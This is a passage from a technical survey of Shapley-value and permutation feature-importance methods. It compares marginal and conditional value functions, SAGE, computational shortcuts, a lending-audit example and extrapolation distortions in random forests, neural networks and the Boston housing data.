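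Song and colleagues showed that a different value function gives the same scores. It sets the value of a subset to the average variance of f that remains when we know all the predictors outside the subset. For a single predictor, this is the total index. The values are then 0.19 for X1, 0 for X2 and 1 for the pair, so the effect of X1 is ½·0.19 + ½·(1 − 0) = 0.595, as before. Averaging over all orderings removes the difference between this function, which measures the variance left while predictors remain unknown, and the earlier one, which measures the variance explained as they become known.

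The Shapley effects and the mean squares of conditional Shapley values use the same conditional expectations, yet they rank X2 and X3 differently.

| Global score | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley, mean square | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Conditional Shapley, mean square | 0.3925 | 0.2025 | 0.25 | 0.845 |
| Shapley effects | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The difference comes from the order of squaring and averaging. X2 contributes 0.9·x2 in half of the orderings and nothing in the other half. A Shapley effect squares these contributions and then averages them, which gives ½·0.81 = 0.405. The mean-square score averages them first, to 0.45·x2, and then squares, which gives 0.2025. X3 contributes the same amount in every ordering, so both methods give it the same score. The mean-square score is therefore lower than the Shapley effect for any predictor whose contribution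 depends on what is already known, which includes every correlated predictor that shares information. "Conditional Shapley importance" is an incomplete description of a global score because it could refer to either calculation.

Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley effects over an older approach that extends the usual decomposition of variance to dependent predictors. This extension requires a distribution without holes, which are combinations of values that never occur together although each value occurs separately. The empty cell in the table of workers is such a hole. Correlated normal predictors, including those in the running example, also fail the requirement. Even where the older approach works, it can give negative importance to a predictor that f uses, ranking it below one that f ignores. Shapley effects are never negative and need only a finite variance.

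Shapley effects also do not change if an analyst replaces a predictor with an invertible transformation of it, such as its logarithm. So two predictors that determine each other exactly have equal effects. Owen and Prieur illustrate this with f = 1,000,000·X1 + X2, where X1 is always 1,000,000 times X2. X1 has a much larger coefficient and variance, but the two Shapley effects are equal. Owen and Prieur find this reasonable because one could write f as a function of either predictor alone. Zhu and Apley would instead score each predictor by its own term, which conflicts with requiring the scores to sum to the variance.

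### SAGE divides predictive performance

Shapley effects describe the predictions, whether or not they are accurate. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley formula to accuracy instead. In their method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), the value of a subset is the fall in expected loss when the model's average prediction gives way to its prediction from that subset:

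v(S) = E[loss(average prediction, Y)] − E[loss(f_S(X_S), Y)].

Here f_S is the expected prediction of the fixed model f given only X_S. The scores sum to the full model's improvement over its average prediction. Covert and colleagues contrast SAGE with scores that remove one predictor from the full set, such as refitting importance, and scores that use each predictor alone. SAGE considers every subset between these extremes.

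With squared error and a model that gives the true average of Y at every combination of predictor values, conditional SAGE scores equal the Shapley effects. In the running example, they are again 0.595, 0.405 and 0.25. For a bad model, the two measures differ. In the earlier case where Y = X1 but the model is f = −X1, the Shapley effect of X1 is 1, the full variance of the predictions. Always predicting the average, zero, gives an expected squared error of 1, while the model's error is 4, so the SAGE score of X1 is −3.

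Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional sampling but use marginal sampling in their algorithm. They acknowledge that the scores then reflect each predictor's information less and the model's mechanism more. In the running example, the marginal SAGE scores are 1, 0 and 0.25. More generally, for a linear model that predicts Y as well as possible, the marginal SAGE score of X_j is b_j·Cov(X_j, f). With coefficients of (1, 1, 0.5), X1 and X2 each score 1.9, and the scores sum to the variance of f.

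This formula can produce negative scores even for a perfect model. Suppose that f = X1 + X2, where X1 has variance 1, X2 has variance 9 and their correlation is −0.9. X1 then scores 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 and X2 scores 9 − 2.7 = 6.3. X1's score is negative because when X1 is high, X2 tends to be so low that the outcome falls. Marginal sampling ignores this correlation, so the partial model that uses only X1 predicts a higher outcome when X1 is high, and it does worse than the average prediction. Owen and Prieur describe the same formula, and the same possibility of negative values, for a game in which a subset's value is the variance of the sum of its members.

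*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that choosing which predictors to keep is a separate modelling decision from computing global Shapley scores, and cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley axioms do not lead to a suitable subset. In the running example too, the two predictors with the highest conditional SAGE scores, X1 and X2, together explain 1 out of a total variance of 1.25, whereas X1 and X3 would explain all of it.

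### How interactions enter the scores

Shapley values also split credit between independent predictors that interact. For example, if X1 and X2 are independent standard normal predictors, f = X1·X2 has variance 1. Neither predictor explains any of this variance alone, because the other has mean zero, but together they explain all of it. Whichever predictor is added second therefore contributes the full variance of 1. Each is second in half of the orderings, so each has a Shapley effect of ½.

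A total-effect score counts the interaction in full for both predictors. With X2 fixed, the variance of f is X2², which averages 1, so X1 has a total index of 1. So does X2, and the two indices add up to twice the variance. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) compares the measures on a model of this kind and calls the Shapley division "more logical". That is persuasive if the aim is to divide a fixed total, but the total index is a better measure of how much f would change if only X1 varied, because varying X1 alone changes the whole interaction term.

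By Owen's theorem, if the predictors are independent, the variance of f splits into one component for each predictor alone and one for each interaction of any size, and each component is divided equally among the predictors involved. Each predictor in a three-way interaction, for example, gets a third of that interaction's component. A predictor's Shapley effect therefore always lies between its main-effect index and its total index. If no interaction involves more than two predictors, the Shapley effect is exactly the average of the two indices, and an analyst can compute it without going through the subsets.

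Shapley effects split the variance of a two-way interaction equally between its predictors, so they can rank predictors differently from total effects. In the earlier example from Molnar and colleagues, X1 had a total effect of 3 and no interactions, while X2 and X3 shared an interaction with a variance of 12. The Shapley effects are therefore 3, 6 and 6. If the coefficient of X1 rose from 3 to 5, its variance contribution would be 25/3, or about 8.3. X1 would then rank first by Shapley effects but last by total effects.

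For f = X1·X2, each predictor has a local Shapley value of x1·x2/2, so its mean-square Shapley score is ¼. Its other scores are 0 (main effect), ½ (Shapley effect) and 1 (total effect).

The split is no longer equal if one of the interacting predictors is correlated with a third. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen describe an outcome Y = Z·W + noise, where Z and W are independent, and a third predictor Q that is correlated with Z but adds nothing once Z is known. If all three are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9 between Z and Q, then Q and W together explain 0.81 of the variance of Z·W, while Z and Q together explain none of it. The Shapley effects are 0.635 for W, 0.23 for Z and 0.135 for Q. W gets more than half because no other predictor can replace it, while Z loses credit to Q.

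In this example we know the formula, so we can trace the uneven split to the correlation. With real data, the effects of the formula and the correlation are difficult to separate. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that when predictors are dependent, there is no single agreed way to divide the variance into individual and interaction parts. A Shapley effect therefore combines interaction and dependence in one number.

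### The cost of computing Shapley values

An exact calculation requires the value of every subset, and d predictors have 2^d subsets. That is 1,024 for ten predictors, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty. Working through the orderings directly takes even longer. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) presents algorithms that reduce the computation from d!·d to 2^d, or from about 36 million to 1,024 for ten predictors. The computation still doubles with each additional predictor.

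Most methods therefore sample orderings or subsets. The SAGE algorithm draws random orderings and adds the predictors one at a time, recording how much each reduces the loss. Covert and colleagues proved that the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so halving the typical error takes four times as many draws. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is a small fraction of the range of the scores, such as 1 per cent.

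Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for local values, computes Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. Each data point is a subset of predictors, and the regression predicts the subset's value from indicators of which predictors it contains. With the right weights, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight; with 15 predictors, a subset of one has about 1,700 times the weight of a subset of seven. In practice, the analyst fits the regression to a sample of subsets and gets estimates for all the predictors at once.

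The conditional versions are also harder to calculate because each subset needs its own conditional distribution. For a linear model with normal predictors, explicit formulas exist, and *Gaussian linear approximation for the estimation of the Shapley effects* (2020) uses them to approximate the effects in nonlinear models. Bachoc describes another option, which uses observed cases with similar values of the known predictors. A calculation that relies on random draws also needs enough of them within each subset. Gnasso shows that averaging B draws inflates the estimated squared error by the conditional variance of f divided by B. When we know only X2 in the running example, that variance is 0.19 + 0.25 = 0.44, so 20 draws add 0.022. To remove this bias, Gnasso splits the draws in half, calculates the error from each half and multiplies the two errors.

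For some kinds of model, the structure of f makes most of this work unnecessary. The marginal Shapley values of a linear model follow directly from its coefficients. For decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact values without listing the subsets. Its original algorithm tracks the share of subsets that lead to each leaf, which takes polynomial rather than exponential time. Where a tree splits on an absent predictor, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases in each. The resulting values are exact for the game defined by these weights, but the weights only approximate the conditional distribution. The values can therefore differ from the true conditional Shapley values, and more computation does not reduce the difference.

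## Should a predictor that the model never uses receive credit?

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the running example, f = X1 + 0.5·X3, where X1 is income and X3 is length of credit history. X2, the average income in the applicant's postcode, has a correlation of 0.9 with X1 but does not appear in the formula. One applicant has x1 = −1, x2 = −1.5 and x3 = 0, so their score is −1, compared with an average of 0.

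Marginal Shapley values attribute the whole shortfall to income. Conditional Shapley values attribute −0.325 to income and −0.675, about two-thirds of the shortfall, to the postcode, which the lender's program never uses.

### The case for giving no credit

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal answer by treating the program as a causal system. They distinguish a person's true characteristics from the inputs the algorithm receives. The two normally match, but anyone with access to the program can enter a different income without changing the postcode. Setting some inputs this way leaves the joint distribution of the others unchanged, so the expected output is the marginal value for the inputs that were set. We don't need to know why income and postcode are correlated to make this argument, because it concerns only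 how inputs affect the output.

In their simplest example, X1 is a fair coin flip coded 0 or 1, X2 is an exact copy of it, and the model is f = X1. The conditional Shapley value of X2 is x1/2 − 1/4, the same as that of X1, while its marginal value is 0. The model f = X2 makes the same prediction in every case that can occur and has the same conditional values. Conditional values therefore cannot show which input a model uses. Marginal values can, but computing them requires evaluating f at the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur.

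Much of the dispute is about whether two functions that agree on all possible data count as the same model. An engineer would treat them as different models because a fault that corrupts X1 would affect only one of them, while someone who studies only the decisions made about real cases could not tell them apart.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue from the dummy axiom instead, but they apply it to f rather than to the value function. By their definition, a predictor is a dummy if changing it never changes the prediction, whatever values the other predictors take. They fitted a lasso regression (a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero) to data on 442 diabetes patients. Seven of the ten predictors had a coefficient of zero, yet all seven received conditional credit. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden predictor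 could therefore wrongly conclude that it does.

Shapley's theorem does not show that the axiom should apply to f, so this argument needs a further premise about what the explanation is for. Zhu and Apley also require zero importance for predictors absent from f, but they tie the requirement to their aim of measuring direct effects on f and accept that it need not hold in causal inference. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a weaker axiom, which requires zero credit for a predictor only if neither f nor the probability density of the data changes with it. This axiom permits credit for the postcode but gives no reason to assign it. It also guarantees zero credit to very few predictors, since even an independent, normally distributed predictor has a density that changes with its value.

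Conditional credit also depends on which unused columns the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality with four predictors, using survey data on 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received conditional credit, and the importance of the other predictors fell.

Suppose the analyst in the lending example adds a second column that duplicates the postcode variable. A postcode column now contributes 0.9·x2 only if it comes before both its duplicate and income, which happens in a third of the orderings. Each postcode column therefore gets 0.3·x2, and income gets x1 − 0.6·x2. For our applicant, the contribution of income shrinks from −0.325 to −0.1, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The marginal values are still −1 for income and 0 for each postcode column.

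### The case for respecting the data

Supporters of conditional sampling want explanations based on predictions for people who could exist. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming predictors are independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extend Kernel SHAP to dependent predictors and report that their version comes closer to the true Shapley values.

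"True" here means the conditional Shapley value. Extrapolation does no harm in a linear model because the formula is the same everywhere, so the marginal values are wrong only if the conditional values are the right target. Janzing and colleagues assume the opposite in their experiments. They ran 1,000 simulations with linear models and measured each method's error against b_j·(x_j − mean), which is the marginal Shapley value by definition. Neither comparison can show which target is right, because both start from an assumed target.

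The objection to impossible cases is more serious for flexible models, which may behave erratically outside the region covered by the data. Frye and colleagues address this problem in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) by training a generative model to fill in the absent predictors with realistic values, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The survey also describes an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits marginal sampling. A developer can train a model that discriminates against real people but not on the unrealistic cases that Kernel SHAP generates, so that the explanation hides the discrimination.

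Aas and colleagues also suggest adding up the credit of dependent predictors and reporting the total for the group. In the lending example, income and postcode together receive −1 under either value function, because the pair is independent of credit history. But the applicant cannot learn from the group's total whether income or postcode lowered the score.

### Two auditors and one lending model

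In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar and colleagues criticize both value functions. They argue that the mathematical properties of Shapley values may not match what people expect from an explanation, and that the underlying game does not fit the questions people use it to answer. They would restrict Shapley values to narrow settings where the interpretation is clear. Chen and colleagues respond that each value function is meaningful in the right setting, and test one application for each.

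Their first test used a logistic regression that predicts default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the predictors by Shapley value and then reset up to ten of them to their means, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they followed the ranking by marginal Shapley value. This is almost inevitable because a logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so resetting one predictor removes exactly its marginal Shapley value. The test also assumes that applicants can change one characteristic without affecting the others.

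For applicants who want to know what they could change, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing them with one chosen reference case instead of the whole population. For example, if the reference case is the same age as the applicant, age receives no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

The second test by Chen and colleagues favoured conditional values, a result that did not follow from the definitions. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 of them plus noise. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. However, they also found that marginal sampling could spread the credit over correlated genes when the model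 was an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients more evenly over such genes. A researcher looking for relevant genes can therefore change the model instead of the value function.

Suppose two auditors examine the lending model. The first has to check whether the program obeys a rule against using postcodes. It does, and the postcode's marginal Shapley value is correctly zero. This auditor could also vary the postcode while holding the other inputs fixed, and see that the score never changes.

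The other auditor wants to know whether income acts as a proxy for postcode, so that people from poorer areas get lower scores. Applicants from an area with x2 = −1.5 do score lower, at 1.35 below average. The marginal value of zero does not reflect this gap. The conditional value of −0.675 reflects only half of it, because the Shapley formula splits the shared information between postcode and income. Adding the duplicate column would shrink the conditional value to −0.45.

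A regression of the scores on postcode would give this auditor the full gap, whatever other columns are in the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that correlation analysis can also identify such proxies. Conditional Shapley values can therefore alert the auditor to a proxy, but they are not the best way to measure its effect. They also cannot establish whether using income is fair.

Neither auditor has asked whether moving house would change the applicant's score. The answer depends on how address and income are causally related in the world, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) builds that relationship into the value function. In its two-predictor linear example, the causal values equal the marginal ones if a common cause explains the correlation, and the conditional ones if the predictors influence each other. For the lending model, moving would not change the score if a common cause,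 such as education, determined both income and address. It could change the score if living in a richer area raised people's earnings. Janzing and colleagues avoid this question because they consider changes to the program's inputs, not to the person.

### Using a known causal order

An analyst who knows that one predictor causally precedes another can restrict the Shapley calculation to orderings that put the earlier predictor first. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) introduced this approach, which gives up the symmetry axiom, so equally informative predictors no longer have to receive equal credit.

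In the lending example, the credit each predictor receives depends on the order. If postcode comes before income, conditional sampling assigns 0.9·x2 = −1.35 to postcode and leaves +0.35 for income. If income comes first, income receives −1 and postcode receives 0, as under marginal sampling. The ordinary conditional Shapley values are the averages of these two results.

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply the method to 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Their model predicts relapse-free survival from gene data, tumour stage, age, sex and tumour site. They measure its accuracy by the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order, for which guessing gives 0.5. The full model reached 0.754 on 169 test patients. Without the genes, a refitted model still reached 0.731, which would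 suggest that the genes hardly matter.

Van de Wiel and colleagues consider this misleading, because genes can affect relapse through the tumour stage. They therefore allow only orderings in which the genes come before the stage. With genes, stage and one other predictor, this leaves three of the six possible orderings.

| Contribution to the C-index | All orderings | Genes before tumour stage |
|---|---|---|
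| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, sex and tumour site | 0.033 | 0.019 |

Most of the difference from the refitting result of 0.023 comes from splitting the information that genes and stage share. Ordinary conditional Shapley values already do this, giving the genes 0.130, and the causal order adds another 0.043.

van de Wiel and colleagues use conditional sampling because they see little sense in accounting for the direction of a dependence while ignoring the dependence itself. In an additive model, marginal sampling would make the order irrelevant anyway, since each predictor contributes the same amount in every ordering. They also warn against reading the results as causal effects without further assumptions. The larger score for genes follows partly from the decision to put them first, so it cannot serve as evidence that this order is correct.

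### Does the choice matter to the people who use the scores?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values on 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets on health, credit, income and fraud. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. They did not know which version they were seeing. They decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

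The table shows odds ratios for three versions, adjusted for differences between cases and participants. A value above 1 means better odds of a correct decision or a higher rating. Accuracy and confidence are compared with giving no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average rating. The "separate marginal" version draws each absent predictor independently, which also breaks the correlations among them.

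| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Separate marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

Only the confidence result for the conditional version and the clarity result for the separate marginal version were statistically significant. None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, although the standard errors for these three, between 0.14 and 0.23, are too large to rule out moderate effects. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues worry that people could rely too much on the model because conditional explanations made them more confident without making them more accurate.

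The study's comparison of the two versions was somewhat uneven because it used neural networks to approximate the Shapley values quickly, and the approximation was less reliable for the conditional version. The network's top predictor matched that of a slower reference calculation 63 per cent of the time for the conditional version and 80 per cent for the marginal version. The participants also judged individual cases rather than checking a model for forbidden inputs or proxies, so the results provide little evidence about which version would serve either auditor better.

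*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, proposes a ten-item reporting checklist rather than trying to settle the dispute. The items include the value function, the reference data, the number of samples and the known ways the method can fail. For tree models on tabular data, the survey recommends marginal values by default, with a discussion of conditional values when the correlation is structural and meaningful. The auditor looking for proxies would need that discussion, because the default gives the postcode a score of zero.

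## How much does extrapolation distort permutation and Shapley scores?

Marginal sampling did no harm in the running example, where the formula for f holds everywhere. For a model trained on data, predictions outside the data envelope depend on how that type of model extrapolates. The distortion therefore depends on how many evaluated points lie outside the envelope and what the model predicts there.

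### How far shuffling moves the points

Suppose X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Their difference has a variance of 2·(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, or a standard deviation of 0.45, so about 5 per cent of real points have X1 and X2 more than 0.89 apart. Shuffling X1 makes the two predictors independent, which raises the variance of the difference to 2 and the share of points more than 0.89 apart to about 53 per cent.

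We can see how extrapolation depends on the correlation by counting the shuffled points that fall outside an ellipse containing 99 per cent of the real points.

| Correlation r | Shuffled points outside the ellipse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 77% |

With only two predictors, extrapolation is rare at moderate correlations and common at strong ones. The 99 per cent boundary is arbitrary, and Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) note in *Variable importance without impossible data* that there is no reliable way to tell exactly where a distribution ends.

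Collecting more data fills the empty regions very slowly. At r = 0.9, fewer than one real case in 250,000 has X1 above 1 and X2 below −1, but we would expect about 126 of 5,000 shuffled cases to fall there.

Marginal Shapley values use the same unrealistic combinations, which arise whenever a subset contains only one of the correlated predictors X1 and X2. Every contribution to the Shapley value of X1 compares a subset with and without X1, and exactly one of those two subsets contains only one of the pair. The independent predictor X3 is added between X1 and X2 in a third of the orderings, so errors outside the data envelope can affect its score too.

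For a case with x1 = x2 = 1, the method values the subset that contains only X1 by keeping X1 at 1 and drawing X2 from the whole population. Among real cases with X1 = 1, 95 per cent have an X2 between about 0.03 and 1.77, but 55 per cent of the draws fall outside that range.

The model's output at combinations of predictor values that require extrapolation has little practical relevance, according to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that even a model with no test error can have very different Shapley values from the true function, so high test accuracy does not rule out distorted scores.

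### What forests and neural networks predict there

Hooker and Mentch tested this on a simple case, Y = X1 + noise. A second predictor, X2, was strongly correlated with X1 but had no effect of its own, and both ranged from 0 to 1. They trained a random forest on 200 cases and repeated this 100 times. The forests' predictions correctly changed with X1 alone where there were data, but they also changed with X2 in the corners where there were none.

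A tree divides the space of predictors into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each leaf. Every point must belong to a leaf, so the leaves at the edge of the data extend into the empty corners, where the tree predicts those same averages.

In some trees, the corner point X1 = 0.9, X2 = 0.1 falls in a leaf with the training cases that have high X1, and the prediction is about 0.9. In others, it falls in a leaf with the cases that have low X2. Their X1 values are also low, so the prediction is about 0.1. A forest with equal numbers of both kinds of tree predicts 0.5.

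Now suppose shuffling moves a case from X1 = X2 = 0.9 to this corner by changing only X2. The prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.5, although X2 is irrelevant. If shuffling had instead changed only X1, from 0.9 to 0.1, the prediction would also have fallen to 0.5, when it should have fallen to 0.1. The forest therefore gives X2 too much importance and X1 too little.

Neural networks' predictions in regions without data vary from one training run to the next. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of the same kind and found that their predictions differed much more far from the data than near it. They compare this to high-degree polynomials, which can swing widely beyond the points used to fit them.

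Extrapolation errors raise permutation importance even if they are as often too high as too low. If the prediction at a shuffled point is wrong by an amount e that averages zero over training runs, the expected squared error rises by the average of e². A predictor with no effect therefore scores this average instead of zero. Marginal Shapley values are less sensitive to such errors because each subset's value averages many predictions, which partly cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors in the same direction.

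### A test with known coefficients

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021), argue against scoring a fixed model on shuffled data. The test behind their argument, which Hooker and Mentch had already described in their earlier paper, uses ten predictors and the outcome

Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 + X5 + 0·X6 + 0.5·X7 + 0.8·X8 + 1.2·X9 + 1.5·X10 + noise.

Each predictor is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. All the predictors are independent except X1 and X2, which are linked by a Gaussian copula. This means drawing two correlated normal values and converting each to its percentile, which makes both predictors uniform but keeps them dependent. Because all the predictors have the same spread, ranking them by the size of their coefficients gives the correct order for marginal permutation importance.

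Hooker and Mentch simulated 50 datasets of 2,000 cases. On each, they trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model, and ranked the predictors by permutation importance. With independent predictors, the rankings were correct for all three models, including the tie among X1 to X5. When the copula's correlation was 0.9, X1 and X2 ranked above X3, X4 and X5, and often above X9, for the forest and the network. The linear model's ranking did not change.

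The ranks here imply only a minimum size for the error. Importance is proportional to the squared coefficient, so X9 should score 1.44 times as much as X1. When X1 ranks above X9, the ratio of their scores is therefore wrong by at least that factor.

The error requires both correlated predictors and a model flexible enough to depart from the true function where it has no data, which is why the linear model does not show it. Hooker and Mentch checked this by changing X1 in individual cases and tracking the prediction. In a simpler two-predictor version, the predictions stayed fairly close to the truth within the range of realistic values but could depart far from it outside that range.

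Extrapolation does not fully explain the forest's result. Suppose Y = X1 + X2 and shuffling changes a case from X1 = X2 = 0.9 to X1 = 0.9, X2 = 0.1. The correct prediction falls from 1.8 to 1.0. Trees that group the new point with the high-X1 cases predict about 1.8, and trees that group it with the low-X2 cases predict about 0.2. These average to the correct value of 1.0. The errors that moved credit from X1 to X2 in the previous example cancel when the two predictors have equal effects.

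Hooker and Mentch recognise this gap and suggest another cause. Correlated predictors with effects in the same direction have a larger joint effect on Y, so the trees split on them more often. The forest therefore fits their effects more closely, especially near the ends of their ranges, where forests tend to flatten an effect. X3, X4 and X5 do not get this benefit. Part of the overrating therefore comes from how the forest fitted the data, before any shuffling.

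The neural network's result depends on how well the network fits the data. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the test with the same sample size and number of replications but different software. The forest again overrated X1 and X2, while the scores for the network and the linear model stayed close to those for independent predictors. The network explained about 99 per cent of the variance in new data, against 85 per cent for the forest. It had probably learned a function so close to the true linear one that it also extrapolated correctly.

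To study the effect of sample size, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of X1 and X2 to 0.8, the same as that of X8, and used samples of 100 to 5,000 cases. Counting from the least important predictor, the correct average rank of X1 and X2 was then 4. In small samples, even weak correlation made X1 and X2 look more important than X3, X4 and X5, whose coefficients were larger. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, where the average rank never fell below 5.

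### Separating extrapolation from compensation

In real data, where nobody knows the correct scores, researchers often compare free shuffling with restricted (conditional) shuffling. Part of the difference between the two scores comes from the compensation effect, so not all of it is distortion from extrapolation.

In the ten-predictor test with a correlation of 0.9, the free score of X1 is 0.167. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated a restricted score of 0.033 from the true function, which extrapolates perfectly, so compensation alone makes the free score five times the restricted score. The ratio is about the same in the running example.

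The same problem affects an example from Hooker and Mentch, who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 predictors. Temperature was important when they shuffled it and scored the existing forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. They use this to show that the choice of measure matters in practice. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the new forest could also use the season and other weather readings in place of temperature.

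### Impossible house prices

Some distortions are too large for compensation to explain. Borgonovo and colleagues analysed the Boston housing data, a standard 1978 dataset with 506 entries and 13 predictors of house values. The values are in thousands of dollars, with a mean of 22.5 and a variance of 84.3. They trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression that included the product of every pair of predictors. The regression was the most accurate on test data, with an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for the network and 0.80 for the forest.

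For the regression, free shuffling gave ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, by far the highest importance score. The table compares the scores of ZN and CRIM, the crime rate, under free and restricted shuffling.

| Predictor | Free shuffling | Restricted shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| ZN | about 220 | 0.72 |
| CRIM | about 95 | 0.65 |

A score of 220 is implausible even without the comparison. If we gave each house the prediction for another house chosen at random, we would remove the information in all 13 predictors, but every prediction would still come from a realistic combination of values. The expected squared error would rise by twice the variance of the predictions, or about 155. Shuffling ZN alone raised the error by more than that, which is possible only if the model's predictions became far more extreme than usual.

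The product terms can produce such predictions. Mase and colleagues plot crime against large lots in the same data and show that shuffling creates combinations unlike any real part of Boston. Areas with both many large lots and high crime are very improbable, so the product of ZN and CRIM stays small in the real data. As an invented example, suppose the product never exceeds 20 and its coefficient is 0.1. The term then adds at most 2 to the prediction for any real area. If shuffling pairs a ZN of 80 with a crime rate of 50, the product is 4,000 and the term adds 400.

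The training data provide little information about how the model should behave at such a combination. The regression also has to estimate coefficients for 78 products from about 400 training cases. In the ten-predictor test, the linear model was safe because both it and the true function were additive. Adding products to a regression removes this protection, even though statisticians still call it linear.

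Restricted methods give different estimates of how much of ZN's score is distortion. The score of 0.72 comes from a method that shuffles only the part of ZN that the other predictors do not explain. A second restricted method, which generates artificial copies of the predictors, gave ZN a score of 54. Both scores are far below 220, but they differ too much to give a reliable estimate of the correct value.

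SHAP values for the same regression were also extreme. House 63 had a market value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, but its SHAP value for TAX, the property-tax rate, was 448. Since Shapley values must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, or about −16.5, the values for the other 12 predictors must total about −465. Borgonovo and colleagues plotted all the predictions that went into the SHAP value of TAX for house 63 and found one of about −1,000, which corresponds to a price of minus $1 million.

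Whether these scores are wrong depends on what the analyst wants to know. As with the faulty sensor, a score of 220 would be a useful warning if something could scramble the ZN column in live use. But it would not show that large lots are the main influence on Boston house prices, or even on the regression's predictions for real houses. Gnasso similarly regards extrapolation as a drawback when the question is what information the predictors carry.

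### Why the forest looks bad in one study and safe in the other

Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect on the forest's scores in the Boston data. This result seems to conflict with the ten-predictor test, where the forest's scores ranked X1 and X2 too high in both studies.

The main reason is that a forest's errors are bounded. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains that a forest averages observed outcomes, so its predictions stay within the range of the outcomes in the training data. A forest that forecasts corn yields can never predict a record harvest. This is a weakness in forecasting, but it limits how much shuffling can distort the scores. House values in the Boston data run from 5 to 50, so no unrealistic combination of predictors can change the prediction of a forest trained on them by more than 45, which makes a SHAP value of 448 impossible.

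Bounded errors can still change a ranking. In the ten-predictor test, the coefficients were close together, so moderate errors moved X1 and X2 past other predictors. The change was detectable because the correct order was known. A similar error in the Boston study's forest would have been hard to notice, because that study had no known order and compared the forest with a regression whose scores were wrong by a factor of perhaps hundreds.

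The Boston network falls between the two. Free shuffling gave RAD, a measure of access to highways, a score about four times as high as restricted shuffling did. Borgonovo and colleagues describe this as inflation, but it does not establish that the network extrapolated badly, because the true function in the ten-predictor test produced an even larger ratio through compensation alone. RAD and TAX were the two most important predictors under all the methods.

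### Checking for extrapolation

An analyst can look for extreme predictions before trusting a permutation score. Borgonovo and colleagues propose plotting the distribution of the model's predictions before and after shuffling one predictor. For the Boston regression, shuffling ZN freely produced a long, heavy tail of predictions that the real cases did not have. Restricted shuffling removed most of this tail. The same check works for Shapley values if the analyst plots all the predictions used to compute one value, as with house 63.

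The plot requires no extra predictions, because the permutation calculation already produces them all. It is most useful when it shows impossible predictions, such as negative house prices. The distribution of predictions can change even when the model is exactly right. For example, if f = X1 − X2 and the correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.45 for real cases and 1.41 after shuffling.

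The plot can also fail to show errors. In the earlier corner example, the forest predicted 0.5 where the correct answer was 0.9. Both values are well within the normal range, so the error wouldn't show up in the tails of the distribution.

For random forests, Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, instead test how far the shuffled points are from the training cases that determine their predictions:

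1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest.
2. Shuffle X_j. For each new point, calculate its average distance from the training cases that share its leaves.
3. Repeat the calculation after shuffling the random column instead. This column is independent of everything else, so shuffling it shows how large the distances are without extrapolation.
4. Test whether the distances for X_j are larger than those for the random column.

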